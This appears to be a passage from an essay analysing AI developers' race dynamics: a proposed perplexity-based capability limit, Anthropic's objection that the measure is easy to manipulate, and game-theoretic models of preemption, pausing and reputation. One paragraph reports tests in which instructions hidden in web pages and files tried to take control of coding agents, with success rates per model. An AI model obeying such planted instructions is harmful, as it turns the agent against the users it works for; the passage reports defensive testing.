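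OpenAI made a broader offer on 30 November 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Developers would raise the limits over time, and each developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The suggested measure was perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

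Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's figures on this measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected it to push developers towards reinforcement learning, a form of training that can improve a model's abilities without improving its predictions of text.

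The proposal resembles a waiting period for everyone, which works only if it covers all competitors and somebody can detect violations. Kaplan's objection concerns detection. If a developer can become more capable without exceeding the limit, its rivals can't tell from the measurements whether it is holding back. Faster reporting would not solve this, because the reported number would still miss some gains in capability.

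### Are developers in a preemption game?

The simple preemption game fits some of this behaviour. Developers watch each other's releases, and each has a reason to hurry if the first powerful system brings a lasting advantage. But developers considering a pause are usually deciding whether to continue developing, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model of when to stop than to Ash's single purchase. If the danger came from development itself, as in that model, a promise to delay a release would not help.

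Developers also compete repeatedly. A company that breaks an agreement over one model can lose its rivals' cooperation over the next, so, unlike Ash and Birch, it has a reason to keep its word. As in the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues, this reason weakens if the next round might decide the race for good.

A reputation for safety can make waiting more profitable, much as credibility rewards careful news outlets. Anthropic advertises tests of whether instructions hidden in web pages and files could take control of coding agents. It reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three of its models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with automatic review. Anthropic commissioned the tests, but publishing the results suggests that it expects customers to value safety. Customers are less likely to reward precautions against harms that fall on other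 people or that nobody has yet seen.

In the current market, a company that releases a good product later can also earn well, because many customers use several products. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 91% used at least two coding tools and 74% used at least three. In Tan's example, raising the follower's share of the prize from 20% to 40% would triple the value at which somebody deploys, from 100 to 300. A developer that expects little to be left for anyone else after the first AGI would not count on such a share, even if its current customers buy from several companies.
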